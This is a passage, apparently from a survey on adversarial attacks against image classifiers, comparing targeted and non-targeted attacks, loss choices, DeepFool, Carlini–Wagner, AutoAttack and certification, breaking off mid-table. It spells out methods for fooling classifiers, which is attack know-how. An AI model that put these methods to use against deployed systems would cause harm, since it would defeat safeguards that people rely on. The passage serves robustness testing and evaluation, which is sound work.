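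Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a targeted attack that chooses its own target. On ImageNet, raising the loss on the true class often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore chose the class that the network considered least likely for the original image, and took repeated steps to lower the loss on that class:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(i)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},t_{\text{least}})\big)\Big),\qquad t_{\text{least}}=\arg\min_k\,p_k(x)$$

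The target class stays fixed throughout the attack. With a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very unlike the true class, for example an aeroplane when the picture shows a dog. But the least likely class is not always the farthest. In the three-class example, C is both the least likely class and the nearest.

The least-likely-class attack made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify most images even with fairly small perturbation budgets. This result measures lost accuracy, so any wrong output counts as a success, even if it isn't the target. Reaching a particular class takes a more careful search. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at random ImageNet classes, the one-step sign method reached the target on 2% of images, even with no limit on ε, while the iterated version reached it on 99%.

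### Why attackers turned to margins

For a non-targeted attack, the usual margin loss is the best rival's logit minus the true class's logit. For a targeted attack, it is the target's logit minus the best logit among the other classes:

$$\text{non-targeted:}\ \max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y\qquad\quad \text{targeted:}\ z_t-\max_{k\neq t}z_k$$

In both cases the attacker raises the loss, and the attack succeeds once the loss is positive. The maximum is set by a single rival class at almost every input, so the gradient involves only two logits and does not mix the directions of several rivals. In the three-class example, the non-targeted gradient points directly toward B, and an L2 step of 0.40 is enough, compared with 0.535 along the cross-entropy direction.

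A margin attack always moves towards the rival class with the highest logit, which at x is B, even though C is nearer. With an L2 budget of 0.35, the attack keeps moving towards B and ends with A still ahead by 0.25. Cross-entropy does better in this example. If we recompute its gradient after every step of length 0.05, C's weight in the gradient gradually grows, and the attack reaches C within 20 steps. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising each rival's margin over the true class separately and keeping the best result is equivalent to the original yes-or-no problem of whether the input can be misclassified within the budget, provided that each search finds its true maximum.

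In practice, margin losses produce stronger attacks on average than cross-entropy. Croce and Hein attacked 43 defended models under L∞. PGD with a fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84% using cross-entropy and 50.42% using the margin loss. They also built Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point found so far. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, so changing the loss helped much more than switching to Auto-PGD.

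Individual models can differ widely from the average. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on many defended networks. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.12% accuracy when PGD used cross-entropy but only 40.07% when it used the margin loss. On a few others cross-entropy was slightly stronger, leaving one network with 46.05% accuracy, compared with 47.02% for the margin loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that the margin loss can be weaker because it discards most of the logits.

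### When the probabilities saturate

Differences as large as 39 points usually have a numerical cause. Suppose we multiply every logit in the three-class example by 100. This changes no predictions and moves no decision boundaries. But B's probability at x falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probabilities of both rivals to zero, so the gradient of cross-entropy on A is also zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose its step, and the sign of zero is zero, so it stays where it started. The margin loss still works because its gradient is just 100 times larger.

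The scale of the logits also affects the mixing. If we halve the original logits instead, C's probability rises relative to B's, and the second sign of the gradient flips. The one-step sign method then goes straight to C and succeeds at 0.214, even though the classifier still predicts the same class for every input.

Saturated probabilities made an early defence, defensive distillation, look more robust than it was. The method trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it had mainly made the logits larger. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Their attack, which uses logits, succeeded on every image. Restoring the division by 100 also made the older attack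 of Szegedy and colleagues work again. It did not do the same for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Yu and colleagues analysed how rounding affects each goal. They considered the part of the cross-entropy gradient that acts on the gap the attacker most needs to close or widen, and worked out its weight before and after success. Here p₁ is the probability of whichever class is currently the prediction, and p_t is the target's probability:

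| Goal | Weight before success | Weight after success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | 1 − p₁ | p₁ |
| Targeted | p₁ − p_t | 1 − p₁ |

When a model is confident, p₁ is close to 1, so a non-targeted attack gets almost no gradient at the start. A targeted attack starts with a weight close to 1 and loses it only after reaching the target. In the original three-class example, the starting weights are 0.16 for the non-targeted attack and 0.80 for a targeted attack on C. This advantage depends on computing the loss from the logits. A program that first computes the target's probability may round it to zero, which removes the targeted gradient as well.

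Several losses now correct for scale. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, which they call the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, this loss equals −2/3 at x however much we rescale the logits. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 48.53% with this loss, compared with 49.46% with the plain margin. A targeted variant replaces the best rival's logit with the target's and adjusts the denominator. It only aims to raise the logit of t above that of y, so a positive value guarantees that the classifier makes an error but not that it outputs t. Yu and colleagues instead keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits before every step, using the gap between the top two logits and a factor that reduces the rounding error. On one CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps of this attack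 reduced accuracy to 65.95%, while AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs at least 4,900 steps, reduced it to 65.87%.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, addresses the minimum-norm form of the non-targeted problem. In each round, it replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current input and applies the method for linear classifiers. It estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing that class's margin by the norm of the margin's gradient, then moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary. The attack repeats these steps from the new input until the prediction changes. The rival class it moves toward can differ between rounds.

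Unlike DeepFool, the margin loss does not divide by the gradient norm. In the three-class example, DeepFool finds C in its first round because the approximation is exact. For each direction chosen at x, the table gives the perturbation size at which A first ties with another class.

| Direction chosen at x | L2 size | L∞ size | Class reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy on A | 0.535 | 0.286 | B |
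| Raise the non-targeted margin loss | 0.400 | 0.286 | B |
| Lower cross-entropy on C | 0.300 | 0.214 | C |
| DeepFool | 0.300 | 0.214 | C |

On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, and the sign method took 80. The comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method's perturbations are suited to L∞, and because the researchers used a single ε for the sign method, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Still, the choice of norm alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference.

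DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. The smallest L2 perturbation meets the class boundary at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool's perturbations often do not. It proposes a successor, SuperDeepFool, that corrects the direction. The original method also cannot aim for a chosen target class, because it always moves toward the boundary it estimates to be nearest.

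### The attack of Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner built their attack for chosen targets and used the penalty form. They compared seven surrogate losses and settled on a margin with a lower limit:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The attacker minimises f, so its sign is opposite to that of the targeted margin loss above. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit before f stops decreasing. With κ = 0, f stops decreasing at a tie. In the three-class example, κ = 1 raises the L2 perturbation needed for C from 0.30 to 0.40, and the model then gives C a probability of 0.72. Attackers use larger values when they want the output to stay the same on a different model. For a non-targeted attack, the inner difference becomes the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

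PGD keeps pixel values valid by clipping them, but clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoid it with a change of variables:

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image and the optimiser can change w freely. For the L2 attack, the complete problem is:

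$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\Big\|_2^2+c\cdot f\Big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

The penalty weight c corresponds to λ in the penalty form, and the attack sets it using the binary search described earlier. For each c, the optimiser can start from several random points near the image, which reduces the risk of ending in a poor local minimum.

The choice of loss mattered more than the change of variables. On MNIST with random targets, the average L2 perturbation was 3.47 with the chosen loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Replacing the change of variables with simple projection did not increase the perturbation, which averaged 3.41. Carlini and Wagner attribute cross-entropy's worse result to the penalty weight. A loss based on the target's probability can be almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary, so a weight large enough to start the search is far too large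 later on. The target's logit rises almost linearly between the two. This explanation is convincing for losses that use the probability directly, but less so for cross-entropy computed from logits, because Yu and colleagues' analysis finds that this loss has a large targeted gradient from the start.

Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% after each successful round. Penalising only the largest change can make the search oscillate between pixels, because another pixel's change can grow as the largest one shrinks. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly and each time freeze a pixel that contributed little.

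The attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. In non-targeted tests on ImageNet, their average L2 size was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but it took no more than a few minutes per image.

### What remains in use

PGD is still a standard tool in 2025 and 2026, often with a newer loss. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it to attack systems that combine predictions from several models. The loss is the Carlini–Wagner margin, which the paper found gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for measuring robustness. Two of its four components are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the targeted difference of logits ratio.

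The margin loss also appears in black-box attacks that use only a model's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence against them that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor for each query. The prediction stays the same but the margin fluctuates, so the attacker cannot easily tell whether a change to the input helped.

The fast gradient sign method and DeepFool now serve mostly as quick tests, baselines or parts of other methods. *MiniFool* (2025) lists both among the established attacks that researchers have tried in particle physics, and notes that they can produce physically impossible inputs such as negative pixel values. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses DeepFool for defence, moving an input that a detector has flagged as adversarial to the nearest other class, which may well be the correct one. The least-likely-class attack,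 which was essentially an iterated sign attack with a particular rule for choosing the target, is absent from the overviews by Yu and colleagues and by Le and colleagues.

Most of the strongest current attacks descend from these methods. *AttackBench* (2024) is a benchmark that gives every attack the same number of model evaluations and compares its results with the best that any attack achieved at each perturbation size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the benchmark's results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD were consistently the best. Scores also varied between software libraries, with Auto-PGD reaching 90.9% of the optimum on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

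## Should a test for mere failure still use targets?

A model resists non-targeted attacks on an input only if it resists every target. One successful search is enough to show that the model fails, but showing that it resists requires ruling out every rival class. A tester can search once for any error, or pick rival classes and search for each one separately. The two methods would agree if searches were perfect, but real searches miss errors, and searching for one class at a time often misses fewer.

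### Class drift

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied black-box attacks that use a model's probabilities but not its gradients. One of them, SimBA, goes through a list of fixed patterns, tries adding and subtracting each one, and keeps a change if it lowers the probability of the true class. Square Attack does much the same with randomly placed square patches. It normally uses a margin loss, but Tariolle and Yger switched it to cross-entropy for their main experiment. With that loss, as in SimBA, any drop in the true class's probability counts as progress, whichever classes gain it. This can lead to what Tariolle and Yger call class drift, where one change to a picture of a pig might favour "wombat" and the next "hippopotamus", and neither class gains enough probability to become the model's prediction.

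Their remedy is to start without a target, find the wrong class with the highest probability after a few changes to the image, and then raise that class's probability for the rest of the attack. Any wrong output still counts as a success, so this remains a test for mere failure. They ran three attacks on 100 images and five ImageNet models, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each attack ran in three modes, for a total of 4,500 runs: without a target, switching to a target partway through, and aimed from the start at the class that a trial non-targeted run had reached. The table gives percentage success rates for the first two modes.

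| Model | SimBA | SimBA with switch | Square Attack | Square Attack with switch | Bandits | Bandits with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 46 |
| ResNet-18 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 35 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 81 | 94 | 25 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 24 |

The large gains are all on ResNet-50, where SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. Giving the attacks the eventual class in advance would have added almost nothing, since that mode reached 70% and 95%. Square Attack already succeeded on every image for the other four models, so its success rate could not improve. Tariolle and Yger repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with five random seeds and found a significant gain each time.

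They also measured drift directly. After 500 iterations of SimBA on ResNet-50, they compared each perturbation with the one produced by targeting the eventual class from the start. The angle between the two was about 80° for the non-targeted attack, close to the 90° expected of unrelated directions, and about 30° with the switch.

Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from its queries, gained nothing from switching to a targeted attack. Tariolle and Yger's explanation is that an estimated gradient already gives the search a direction. This fits the results better than the idea that the targets were poor. Although the switch rarely chose the class that the non-targeted run had reached, aiming at that class directly did not help either.

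A margin loss also removes the benefit of the switch, because it always pushes up the highest-scoring wrong class. With 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy alone, 98.0% with cross-entropy and the switch, and 98.7% with the margin loss, with or without the switch. Tariolle and Yger argue that their method is still useful because a margin loss needs the logits. However, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can usually compute the margin. Where the attack allows it, changing the loss is simpler for a tester than adding the switch.

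The choice of target strongly affects success. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong class, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the results with no target. Aiming at the wrong class with the highest probability on the original image worked nearly as well as aiming at the class chosen by the switch. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images with the first method and 80% with the second, and Square Attack succeeded on 96% with either. Running five exploratory iterations before choosing the target raised Square Attack's success rate to 99%. The timing of the switch made no significant difference between 5 and 500 iterations.

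The switch brought no significant gain on two adversarially trained models, which had learned from attacked images. On the ResNet-50 version, Tariolle and Yger found that the attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did. Only 9 or 10 of the 50 images fell in between, where a better direction could have saved time. All the experiments used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave a lot of room for drift, so the effect may be smaller with ten classes.

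Even a non-targeted attack that does not drift may reach only a few of the other classes. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) built an attack from a single image filter, a small grid of weights that computes each pixel's change from its neighbours. They optimised the filter on 1,000 images to cause any error at all, and applied it to new ones. If successful attacks on their ResNet-50 had been spread evenly, each class would have received about 0.1% of them. With a weak perturbation, 39.1% of successful attacks were classified as "window screen", and the next most common class received 1.6%. With a stronger perturbation, "swing" received 20.1% and "mountain bike" 10.4%, and none of the five most common classes had been in the top five with the weak perturbation.

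Some of this concentration comes from the method, since one filter adds a similar texture to every image. Attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image may spread their errors more widely. Still, a tester who keeps seeing the same few wrong classes learns little about the others.

### One run for each rival

The systematic alternative is to try every rival in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this MultiTargeted. Each run of PGD picks one rival t and raises the difference between its logit and the true class's:

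$$z_t(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)$$

The next run starts over with a different wrong output as its target. The test counts a failure as soon as any run produces any wrong output, whether or not it was the target, so the test as a whole is non-targeted even though each search is targeted.

In the three-class example with an L2 budget of 0.35, the ordinary margin attack moves toward class B and fails. MultiTargeted also runs an attack that targets class C, and this one succeeds.

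Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best perturbation if the model is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex, and there is at least one run per rival. For one fixed rival, the difference above is a linear function of the input, so any local maximum on a convex set is also the global maximum. The margin loss takes the highest of several such functions and can have a separate local maximum for each rival, so a search that starts near the wrong one gets stuck there.

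Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage of using targets with an input that is a single number. Only moving it left causes an error, but the margin loss rises in both directions. From a random start, PGD goes the wrong way half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability 75%. Two MultiTargeted runs, one for each rival class, always succeed. They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and gave PGD two restarts on each. PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one rival class was reachable. MultiTargeted found an error in every case where one existed. The advantage is therefore largest for models with few weaknesses, which testers are most likely to overrate.

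Neural networks are not linear, so the theorem does not cover them, but networks trained to resist attacks are often close to linear near ordinary inputs. Gowal and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 44.51% accuracy under tuned non-targeted PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. For a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. These gains are small, but a single MultiTargeted run per rival class beat hundreds of non-targeted restarts.

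On MNIST, however, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear near the test images, so individual runs often get stuck. Gowal and colleagues conclude that extra restarts help more in this case than choosing targets. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear.

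The price is easy to calculate:

$$\text{gradient steps per image}=\text{steps per run}\times\text{restarts per target}\times\text{number of targets}$$

The CIFAR-10 comparison used 1,000 steps, 20 restarts and 9 targets, or 180,000 gradient steps for an image on which every attempt failed. On ImageNet, 200 steps and 20 restarts for each of the 999 wrong classes would take almost four million. Gowal and colleagues reduce the computation by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With the same total number of steps, two targets were enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 networks and to beat it on all three of their ImageNet networks.

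### The targets inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used targets in AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

| Component | How it searches | Targets | Work per resistant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | lowers the true class's probability | none | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio | raises one rival at a time | 9 | 900 steps |
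| FAB | looks for the nearest boundary with one rival at a time | 9 | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random patches without using gradients | none | 5,000 queries |

Targets reduce the computation needed for FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current input. The non-targeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and one other class, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of classes.

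Croce and Hein tested targeted and non-targeted attacks on defended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeted Auto-PGD left lower accuracy than non-targeted Auto-PGD with the corresponding loss in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB left lower accuracy than non-targeted FAB in 29 of 32. Among the 24 CIFAR-10 networks they attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255, adding targets to Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by a median of about 2.8 percentage points. The largest drop was 12.5 points, from 48.41% to 35.93%.

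The comparison somewhat favours targets, because the targeted version made nine runs and the non-targeted version five. Gowal and colleagues gave both sides the same number of steps and found smaller gains from using targets, though on fewer models. MNIST is an exception here, as it was in their results. Of nine MNIST networks, non-targeted Auto-PGD was stronger on six and targeted Auto-PGD on two, with one tie.

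Tariolle and Yger's negative result on adversarially trained models doesn't rule out drops of this size. They used 50 images per model, so each image accounted for two percentage points, and a gain of two or three points would have been almost impossible to detect.

The choice of loss can matter far more than whether the attack uses targets. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with non-targeted cross-entropy. When the attack used the difference of logits ratio loss instead, accuracy fell to 0.49% without targets and 0% with them.

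Croce and Hein kept one non-targeted cross-entropy attack in the ensemble, partly because it gave their best results on models with random components. Such a model may classify the same input differently each time, so an input that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next attempt. The cross-entropy attack keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur.

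Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 defended models without random components had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points.

Nine targets cover every incorrect class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but less than 1% of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Melamed and colleagues give examples of successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd, which show that the easiest class to target need not be near the top of the ranking. Testing only nine targets saves computation, but it makes a high score on ImageNet weaker evidence of resistance than the same score on CIFAR-10.

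### What testers use in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers that scores models with AutoAttack, plus attacks designed for particular defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's current standard tool. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 has 98 models, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place on CIFAR-10.

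Researchers use AutoAttack in different ways. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for the main results and adds PGD with 20 and with 100 steps to check whether the attacks have run long enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four AutoAttack components on 1,024 images for each model. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) combines AutoAttack with the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB as too weak to matter for the models it tests and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

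So a standard test for mere failure in 2026 does use targets, but it judges success without them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes the usual criterion, under which an attack succeeds if any other class has a higher logit than the true class. This criterion can fail for defences that add dummy classes, which are the paper's subject. Suppose a model has an extra output that it translates back into "pig" before answering. An attack that pushes a picture of a pig into this output meets the criterion, but the final answer is still right. The tester then has to target only the other real classes.

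### When the tester picks targets at random

Targets help when the test counts every error and the search covers the promising rival classes. A test that tries one random target per image can make a model look much safer than it is. If only one of 999 rival classes is reachable from an image, a random target will be that one about 0.1% of the time. The search might still reach that class while aiming for another, but Tariolle and Yger's results with random targets suggest that a tester should not rely on this.

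A well-known claim of robustness rested on targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a training method that penalises a network when its logits for an image differ from its logits for an attacked copy. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for their version of ordinary adversarial training. The attacks aimed at a random class or the least likely one, and took at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues left out non-targeted attacks because, as Kurakin and colleagues had found, these often only confuse one breed of dog with another. They were following published advice, and they stated openly that all their ImageNet figures were for targeted attacks.

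Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 greatly reduced the models' accuracy, so they let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps.

| Test, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
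| Kannan and colleagues: random or least likely targets, at most 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues: random targets, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues: no target, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

With random targets, the longer attack made the model predict the target class on 98.6% of images. Most of the claimed robustness therefore disappeared while the attack still used targets, and dropping them removed only another half a point, so stopping the attack too early was a larger mistake than using targets. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased ones. Their paper reports results for an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network, so the two figures may not describe the same model.

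Engstrom and colleagues also object to evaluating a defence with a targeted goal. Forcing a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so an attack that can do it is stronger, but a defence that only resists random targets has achieved less than one that resists all errors. They still restricted their main result to targeted attacks because Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness under those conditions.

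A comparison by Gowal and colleagues isolates the effect of the goal better. Xie and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks, one standard and one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. The network with the extra layers did better against random targets and appeared to do better under ordinary non-targeted PGD, but the two did equally well under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduce the number of classes an attacker can reach from each image. This helps against random targets, but an attacker who accepts any error needs only one reachable class.

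### What the guidelines recommend

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends using both kinds of attack and stating which one produced each result. According to the paper, a non-targeted attack is easier in theory, but targeting each of the other classes sometimes works better in practice. The two attacks optimize different losses, so each can succeed where the other fails.

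Other items in their checklist matter just as much for a test with several targets. One is to combine results image by image. Suppose attacks aimed at class B fool a model on 30 of 100 images and attacks aimed at class C fool it on 30 different ones. Reporting only the best result gives a failure rate of 30%, but together the attacks fool the model on 60% of the images. Another item is to double the number of steps and check that the success rate stays the same, which would have exposed the problem with adversarial logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps.

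They also ask researchers to state the attacker's goal before testing. For a malware detector, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless, in which case a test aimed at that outcome is the right one. The same reasoning would justify ignoring confusions between dog breeds, as long as the claim is equally narrow. A tester could group the breeds and count any output outside the group as a failure, which still covers every target that matters.

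### Why training uses the non-targeted goal

Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues write the standard form as a minimum over a maximum, where θ stands for the model's parameters and 𝔼 for the average over the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

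The inner maximisation is the non-targeted attack in budget form, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss that it finds.

Lowering the worst-case loss protects against all targets. If the highest cross-entropy on y is below log 2, no perturbation within the budget can produce another class. This guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the maximum.

A targeted inner attack lowers the loss on some class t instead, and the input it finds may not be the one with the highest loss on y. In the three-class example with an L2 budget of 0.45, moving the full distance straight towards B gives a loss of 0.83 on the true class A, while moving the same distance towards C gives 1.71. If the training procedure draws B as its random target, the model trains on the milder case and remains weak against moves towards C until a later draw selects C.

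Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks in training as well as in testing. Engstrom and colleagues list this as one way adversarial logit pairing departs from the formula above, and also point out that part of its training loss comes from unattacked images. However, Gowal and colleagues describe training with random targets as usual practice on ImageNet, and their three ImageNet networks, all trained that way, still showed some resistance to non-targeted attacks.

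One could instead target every rival class during training and keep the worst result, but this would take too much computation. Kannan and colleagues estimate that adversarial training multiplies ordinary training time by about the number of attack steps. Their ImageNet training took about six days on 53 graphics cards. Targeting all 999 rivals would require 999 times as much computation for the attacks, and training already attacks each image many times. A tester can try more targets because they attack the finished model only once.

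### What a certificate has to prove

A failed attack does not show that no attack would succeed. A certificate does, by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The true class has to stay ahead of every rival everywhere within the budget, so the smallest margin must be positive:

$$\min_{k\neq y}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ m_k(x+\delta)>0$$

In the three-class example, an L2 budget of 0.25 cannot reduce A's margin below 0.75 over B or 0.50 over C, so the input is certified. A budget of 0.35 still leaves A at least 0.25 ahead of B, but it can put A as much as 0.50 behind C. Checking only B, the second most likely class, would miss this error.

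AutoAttack can stop at nine target classes because one success proves that the model fails, even if other classes remain untried. But a certificate for an ImageNet model has to cover all 999 rival classes, since missing even one invalidates the claim.

To prove that the model never outputs a particular target t, it is enough to show that some class, not necessarily the true one, always has a higher logit than t. In the variant of the example with a fourth class D, D's logit is always higher than B's, so an attacker cannot force the model to output B but might still be able to force C or D.

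Certificates for neural networks rely on lower bounds, which can fail to prove that a safe input is safe. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on accuracy under attack, while attacks give an upper limit. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had trained it for certification and proved that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves 0.64% of the test images undecided.

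Such close agreement is unusual. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that certification mostly worked for networks designed for it, and that the best uncertified defences appeared far more robust, although that robustness was only estimated. They also stressed that a certificate covers only the inputs someone has checked, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones.

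## How much harder is it to force a chosen class?

Forcing a chosen class takes at least as large a perturbation as causing any error. In published averages for image networks, the L2 perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen class is roughly 1.3 to 3 times as large as the one needed to reach the nearest wrong class. The ratio depends on the norm, the number of classes and the pair of classes.

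### Two meanings of "stronger"

Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger, largely because they mean different things by "stronger". Carlini and Wagner call non-targeted attacks "strictly less powerful" because they are comparing what each goal demands of the attacker. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) concludes that targeted attacks are much weaker, meaning that they lower a model's accuracy less.

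A targeted attack has fewer acceptable outputs than a non-targeted one, so it is harder and succeeds less often. In the three-class example, an L2 budget of 0.35 is enough to cause an error but not to produce class B.

But Lindqvist's figures are too extreme for this to be the whole explanation. On a small CIFAR-10 network with 84.3% accuracy, the non-targeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack reduced accuracy to 8.5%, while the same attack with random targets reduced it only to 84.0%. Carlini and Wagner had reached every target on every image, on a network of similar accuracy. An image that ends up in its target class counts as an error, so 84.0% accuracy means that Lindqvist's attack reached its target on at most 16% of images, and the network had misclassified almost that many before the attack. This attack sets no upper limit on the perturbation, so distance cannot be the reason and the search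 itself must have failed, perhaps because of a faulty set-up. Lindqvist's results for PGD with a budget of 8/255 are more believable, with 10.9% accuracy after the non-targeted attack and 44.9% after the targeted one.

Lindqvist also cites *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) as finding that even worst-case targeted attacks are much weaker. The paper describes a contest in which teams attacked hidden defences they could not query. The best non-targeted entry caused an error in 78% of cases, and the best targeted entry produced the chosen class in 40%. The organisers also calculated each non-targeted attack's score against the defence that resisted it best. They left this score out for targeted attacks because it was always zero, and "much weaker" comes from the sentence explaining the omission. Lindqvist took "worst case" to mean the toughest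 target class, but in that sentence it means the toughest defence. The contest therefore provides little evidence about how far away a chosen class is in a model the attacker can see.

The comparison by Croce and Hein, in which adding targets usually lowered accuracy further, does not contradict the claim that forcing a chosen class is harder either. They counted every error as a success, so the comparison did not measure how hard it is to reach one particular class.

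### The easiest, a random and the hardest target

For each norm, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported the mean perturbation size for three choices of target class. The best case is the incorrect class that needs the smallest perturbation, the average case is an incorrect class drawn at random, and the worst case is the incorrect class that needs the largest. They used 1,000 images from each data set, and their attack produced the target class every time. The table gives their means and the ratios calculated from them. L0 is the number of changed pixels.

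| Norm | Data set | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
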